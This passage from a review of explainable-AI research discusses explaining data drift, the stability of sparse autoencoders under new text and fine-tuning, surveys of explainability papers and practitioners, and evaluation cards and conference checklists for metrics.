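Comparing explanations payment by payment produces too many numbers for a person to follow, so some researchers track summaries instead. A prototype is an example that stands for many similar cases, such as a typical account takeover. In *Explaining Data Changes with Prototypes*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) explain a random forest, a collection of many decision trees, with a few prototypes and compare the prototypes from before and after a change in the data. According to Stefanowski, their measures include the number of prototypes, how far their centres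 have moved, and the average distance from each prototype to the nearest one in the other set. For example, if the typical amounts in fraud cases were €1 and €900 before a change and are €1 and €400 after it, the distances from the old prototypes to the nearest new ones are €0 and €500, an average of €250. In experiments on artificial and real data streams, these measures helped to detect drift, and plots of the prototypes' features helped to show which features were involved.

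Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, summarise counterfactuals in a similar way. They divide cases into groups and find one change that would flip the decision for each group. When a drift detector raises an alarm, they recompute both. If a group's centre has moved, the data have probably shifted there, and if the required change differs, the decision boundary has probably moved. They read these results together with statistics on the data and on the model's performance, because each gives only partial information.

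They compare the old and new changes by cosine similarity, which ignores size. In the first loan example, the required increase in income goes from 2 to 3. The direction is the same, so the similarity is 1, yet the old advice no longer works. In the second version, the easiest single change switches from income to savings, so the similarity is 0. Anyone monitoring whether advice has expired should therefore track the size of the change as well as its direction.

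Both approaches use explanations to detect and describe drift, and both largely assume that those explanations are reliable. Prototypes and groups can also move because the algorithm divided similar data differently. Computing them several times on different samples from the same period would show how much movement to expect without drift.

### A fixed vocabulary for a changing model

Another way to keep explanations comparable over time is to fix the concepts they use. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a small decision tree to early data. Each end point of the tree is a rule, such as "over 65 with high blood pressure", that serves as a concept. A neural network learns to assign patients to these concepts, and a final layer predicts the outcome from the assignments. Updates change the network and the final layer but not the rules.

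The researchers tested this on three sets of health data, including intensive care records divided into four periods between 2001 and 2012. The network and the tree assigned a patient the same concept in 81% to 91% of cases. When they built a new tree for each slice of data, agreement in their comparison fell from 89% to 69%.

Explanations that use a fixed vocabulary are easier to compare but can still be wrong. At 81% agreement, the top concept in the explanation for 19% of patients is a rule they do not satisfy. The rules keep their wording when the final layer changes, so a concept that once raised the predicted risk could later lower it. An auditor would have to track the concepts' weights as well as their names. The study did not test whether clinicians understand or trust these explanations.

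### Sparse autoencoders on new text and new models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem when used to explain language models. Researchers train an SAE on one collection of text, then use it to explain the model on other text. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs and transcoders on web text from after the models were trained, on financial filings, and on prompts meant to make models invent facts. They argue that new text rotates the main directions of a model's activity away from the ones the SAE learned.

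The method does not change the encoder, so the same features activate with the same strengths. It rotates the features' directions to align with the model's activity on the new text, then adjusts them to reconstruct that activity more accurately. This took half a second for GPT-2 Small, while training a new SAE took about 39 minutes. The table shows a faithfulness score for that model, where higher is better, based on how far its output falls when the evaluator removes the 32 most important features.

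| Tool | New text | Unchanged | Retrained | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Later web text | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| SAE | Financial filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| SAE | Prompts for invented facts | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 |
| Transcoder | Later web text | 1.017 | 1.118 | 1.494 |
| Transcoder | Financial filings | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.618 |
| Transcoder | Prompts for invented facts | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.963 |

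Realigning gave the best score in every row. Retraining usually helped, but it made the transcoder worse on the prompts for invented facts. The comparison includes no scores on the original kind of text, so it shows that the tools can be improved for new text but not how much the shift had harmed them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, realigning raised an SAE's score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

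The metric that motivates the method can mislead a developer who monitors nothing else. Lim and colleagues define a "faithfulness gap" as the distance between the main directions of the tool and those of the model's activity. For the transcoder on the prompts for invented facts, rotation alone closed this gap completely, from 7.63 to 0, but the faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.44, the lowest of the three versions. With the adjustment added, the gap was 1.59 and the score rose to 0.96.

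Realigned features may also need new labels, because a feature still switches on for the same words but has a different direction, and so a different effect on the output. In one example, three features together pushed GPT-2 away from naming nationalities according to the original transcoder, but towards naming them according to the realigned one.

Probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activity, can also perform worse when the data shift. Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Google DeepMind's safety researchers in which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse on shifted data than methods that used the model's full activity.

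In all these tests, the language model stayed the same. Fine-tuning changes the model, so an SAE or probe made for the old version may describe the new one incorrectly. Training a new SAE for each version creates another problem, because two SAEs can differ even when the model does not. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and text with different random starts. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match in the other SAE. About 53% of features were shared for GPT-2, but only 9% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the SAEs on text unlike the model's training data can lower the share further. For Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% with text the model had written and 13% with one set of instructions.

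A developer who trained one SAE before fine-tuning Llama and another afterwards might therefore find that 90% of the features had disappeared, even if fine-tuning had changed almost nothing. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the developer would need to train a second SAE on the original model as a baseline. Using the original SAE unchanged on both models would avoid random differences between SAEs, but the developer would then have to remove or edit each feature to check that it still had the same effect in the fine-tuned model.

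## Surveys of research papers and practitioners

Many of the tests described so far are several years old, but people may not use them. Surveys can show what researchers and practitioners do, or at least what they report doing, but not whether a metric is valid, because a popular metric can still measure the wrong thing.

### What 617 papers claim

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed papers from 2023 and 2024 at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers that were not mainly about explainability. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of the remaining 617 papers claimed. The researchers repeated the procedure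 for the 2025 meetings of CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing).

| Claim in the paper | Machine learning conferences | CVPR | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| It demonstrates a concrete benefit, such as finding a model's faults | 76% | 85% | 86% |
| It tests faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| It proposes a new metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
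| It includes a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| It gives a formal definition of explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |

The 56% includes weak tests as well as strong ones, since a paper would count if it ran just one removal test with an arbitrary replacement value. Some papers without a test may not have needed one. The language model classified about half of the papers as mainly about models designed to be interpretable, where the explanation is often the model itself, and only a quarter as mainly about explanations of black-box models.

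The researchers checked 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for features that few papers have. If the model answered 12% of questions wrongly at random, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if no paper contained one. It probably made fewer mistakes on user studies, which are easy to recognise, than on formal definitions, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm this. The figures for CVPR and ACL are even less certain. All the CVPR percentages match whole numbers of papers out of 26, so the 19% with user studies is probably five papers.

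A language model can do this kind of work under stricter checks. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used one to find out whether 56,800 AI papers documented their code, data and experiments. They developed their questions on 400 papers that people had already annotated, dropped the questions the model answered poorly, and evaluated 160 randomly chosen papers by hand.

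The share of papers with user studies also depends on how researchers count. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. A search of titles and abstracts for phrases about human testing narrowed these to 253, of which 128 (0.7% of the total) had tested a method with people. The true share is probably much higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but left out "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

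Human testing therefore seems uncommon, although its exact frequency is uncertain. The 77% figure for papers with new methods is harder to interpret because Moshkovitz and colleagues give no comparable figure for other branches of machine learning, where new methods may be just as common.

### Thirty-four users of explanation methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Of the 43 people who replied, nine had used only interpretable models. The main results cover the other 34. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, they could choose more than one answer.

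| How they checked | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct | 5 | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 3 | 8.8% |

The last two rows make up the 23.5% who either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

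When asked about difficulties, 15 people (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users. Nine were unsure how to choose a method's settings. Feature attribution was the most used type of explanation, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. Eighteen people had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while only ten cited rigorous research.

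A sample of 34 is enough to show that these problems exist among people who use explanations, but too small to show how common they are. Even if the sample were a random one of all users, the true share who do not know how to check quality could be anywhere from 29% to 61%, and the share who assumed faithfulness or did not evaluate it could be anywhere from 12% to 40%. The sample was not random, and 24 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. Only three had used explanations to comply with regulations, so the results provide little evidence about banks.

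Most respondents nevertheless found explanations useful. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly and 11 said it had helped moderately. Since 15 of the 34 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, at least seven of those 15 must have found explanations helpful anyway. They may have had other evidence of a benefit, such as a fault that an explanation helped them find. They may also have been persuaded by explanations that merely looked sensible, as seems to have happened in some of the experiments with fraud analysts. The survey relied on respondents' own judgments of how much the method had helped, rather than on measurements. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to take part.

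The survey data do not establish the paper's claim that practitioners ignore metrics because the metrics "lack proven relevance to their real-world workflows". About a third of respondents did use a metric, and none of the published questions covered why the others did not. Some may have lacked easy-to-use software, since convenience was the most common reason for choosing an explanation method.

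### Foundations before new methods

Based on the two surveys, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should have agreed on what the methods were meant to achieve before building them. They want the field to prioritize four problems that depend on one another.

Researchers first need to define what an explanation is for. LIME, for example, requires a choice of neighbourhood around the input, but nobody has specified which aspect of the explanation this choice should control. Second, researchers need to state which properties the explanation must have. Faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. A saliency map may correctly mark a lesion but not help with the diagnosis because the radiologist has already seen it. Third, they need to test those properties in a way that relates to a real task. Fourth, they need to connect the explanation to something its reader can do. A fraud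 analyst who learns that a model relies on timestamps cannot retrain it, so the bank needs a way to pass that finding to someone who can.

For the third problem, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers validate each automatic metric as a stand-in for human performance on a particular task. A bank might test whether analysts catch more fraud when they use explanations with better deletion scores. If they do, the bank could use the score instead of running more experiments on that task. This would show whether the metric predicts usefulness, but not whether it measures faithfulness. Faithfulness matters more to an auditor who wants to know if a model uses a forbidden feature.

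In their proposal, Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to people, and they do not call for a halt to new methods. They exempt work that studies a model's internals mainly for scientific understanding. They also answer three objections.

Moshkovitz and colleagues use "foundations" to mean goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about existing ones. Some researchers may object that many current methods are broken, so it would be better to discard them and try new ones than to build a theory around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that researchers need tests to know which methods to discard. This answers the objection, but the long dispute over the model-randomisation check shows that such tests need as much scrutiny as the methods.

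Another objection is that new methods bring practical benefits quickly, whereas foundations may take years. The paper's reply is that sound principles could eventually bring larger advances and save effort on dead ends, but it offers little evidence for this prediction. Its survey suggests a better answer, which is that quick experimentation helps only if people can tell whether the new method is an improvement. Of the 34 respondents, 15 did not know how to check.

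The third objection is that in deep learning, working methods came before the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see predictions becoming more accurate, while explainability has no such signal. This is their most convincing reply, but it is a stronger argument for better evaluation than for formal definitions. Shapley values have a precise definition, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they cannot reliably show whether a model's score rises or falls with a feature.

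In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes that the field will find a shared challenge like ImageNet, which became the standard measure of progress in computer vision. Finding one may be difficult because people can label photographs but not the correct explanations of an ordinary model's outputs. The paper argues against a single universal benchmark for studies with people, since these studies have different tasks and goals.

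In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2025), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg had already made the related complaint that the purpose of explanation algorithms is often unclear. They compare explanations to statistics, which summarise something complicated in a few numbers and are useful only if people know what question the numbers answer.

The position paper ends with a five-point checklist for authors: a clear definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. Srinivas admits that the team's own papers do not always meet all five points, and he does not expect every paper to do so. He may expect every paper to meet the second point, since he suggests that authors consider removing claims that are hard to refute.

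### Eleven surveys and a card for metrics

Gipiškis and Kurasova reached similar conclusions in May 2026 from eleven surveys of evaluation metrics, published between 2021 and 2025 and including the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. They identified five recurring problems:

1. Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property they measure.
2. They report scores without the context in which those scores are valid.
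3. They seldom analyse a new metric's sensitivity or stability.
4. They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
5. They do not consistently say whether software for the metric exists, and some metrics have none.

The review lists five known faults in metrics, but doesn't count how many metrics have each one or say how the eleven surveys were chosen. The surveys also differ on which kind of evaluation is most common. Several found that automatic tests dominate the field, while one from 2021 found that the most common measures were of how well people and AI perform a task together.

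To address these problems, Gipiškis and Kurasova propose an evaluation card, a one-page form to accompany any paper that introduces a metric. They base it on the model card, a standard document about a model's uses and performance. The evaluation card has 12 fields, which they fill in for the deletion score as an example. The table gives the main entries.

| Field | Entry for the deletion score |
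|---|---|
| Property | Faithfulness, judged by whether the model needs the highlighted features |
| Level of evaluation | Functionally-grounded, without human participants |
| Context | Attributions for single predictions by image or language models |
| Assumptions | Removing important features weakens the prediction, and the replacement value does not itself disrupt the model |
| Software | Available, with a link |
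| Validation evidence | Very sensitive to the replacement value; moderate to high computing cost |
| Ways to game it | Highlight features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failures | Strongly correlated features |
| Related metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness; may disagree with Faithfulness Correlation |
| If metrics disagree | Prefer it to insertion when the aim is to find features the model needs |
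| Limitations | May measure robustness to missing data; do not use alone |

A bank could learn several things from this card before running any tests. The context field does not mention tables of payments, which the bank's fraud model uses. The card lists correlated features as a cause of failure, and payment data often contain them. The bank would also learn that it had to justify its replacement values.

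However, the example contains an error that could reverse a bank's conclusion. Its entry on gaming says a quick drop in the model's confidence can give a misleadingly high score, but a quick drop gives a low deletion score, and lower scores are better. The entry on correlated features has the same error. A reader who took high scores as good would choose the worse explanation, and the template has no field for whether high or low scores are better.

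The card also describes a metric in general, so a card that the metric's inventors fill in once would not record the settings that later users choose. Many problems arise from those settings, and Wickstrøm and colleagues could change which explanation method won by changing these alone. A metric can have a complete card and still be invalid, because the form does not require it to pass a test. The validation entry for the deletion score, for example, mostly describes a weakness.

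### Whether cards and checklists change practice

The evaluation card is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but older cards and checklists offer some guidance. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with a median length of about 240 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found model documentation weak on limitations and evaluation procedures. Similar fields matter most in a card for metrics.

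According to Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, most cards for reporting evaluations remain proposals. They built a system that fills in such cards automatically and applied it to 635 AI benchmarks. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information they looked for, or about three of 28 fields. This probably understates the documentation that exists, because their system had a matching benchmark card for only 211 of the 635.

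Unlike the makers of a voluntary card, conferences can require authors to answer questions before submitting a paper. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that four language-processing conferences used in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to say whether their papers reported details such as the number of training runs. Eight of ten items were reported more often than in 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. But researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures came from authors, who may have overstated what they reported. The rates hardly changed over the following year.

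Some authors probably filled in the checklists without much thought. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would suggest. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were inaccurate. At NeurIPS in 2019, 34% of the reviewers asked found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). At two of the language conferences in 2021, 77% of the reviewers asked called them at least somewhat useful.

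Coakley and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether checklists change what papers contain, because they examined the papers themselves over 11 years. The share of experimental papers that offered their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but the rise began before the checklists. For each of seven kinds of information, the researchers compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each of five conferences introduced a checklist or similar guideline. The rate increased in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, no more than chance would produce.

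This comparison could miss a real effect. For instance, once 91% of papers use public data, that share cannot keep rising at its old rate. One conference also had only two years of results after introducing its checklist. The clearest exception was the description of computer hardware, which improved faster at all five conferences after the change. At NeurIPS, the yearly gain rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

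Researchers can easily report their hardware without revealing any weakness in their work. The inventor of a metric has less reason to explain how others could game it, and a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the explanation is complete. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding their card to existing conference checklists, starting with workshops, and letting language models draft the factual fields. The evidence on hardware suggests that this checklist would work best for simple facts, such as the replacement value, the share of features removed and whether a high score is good.
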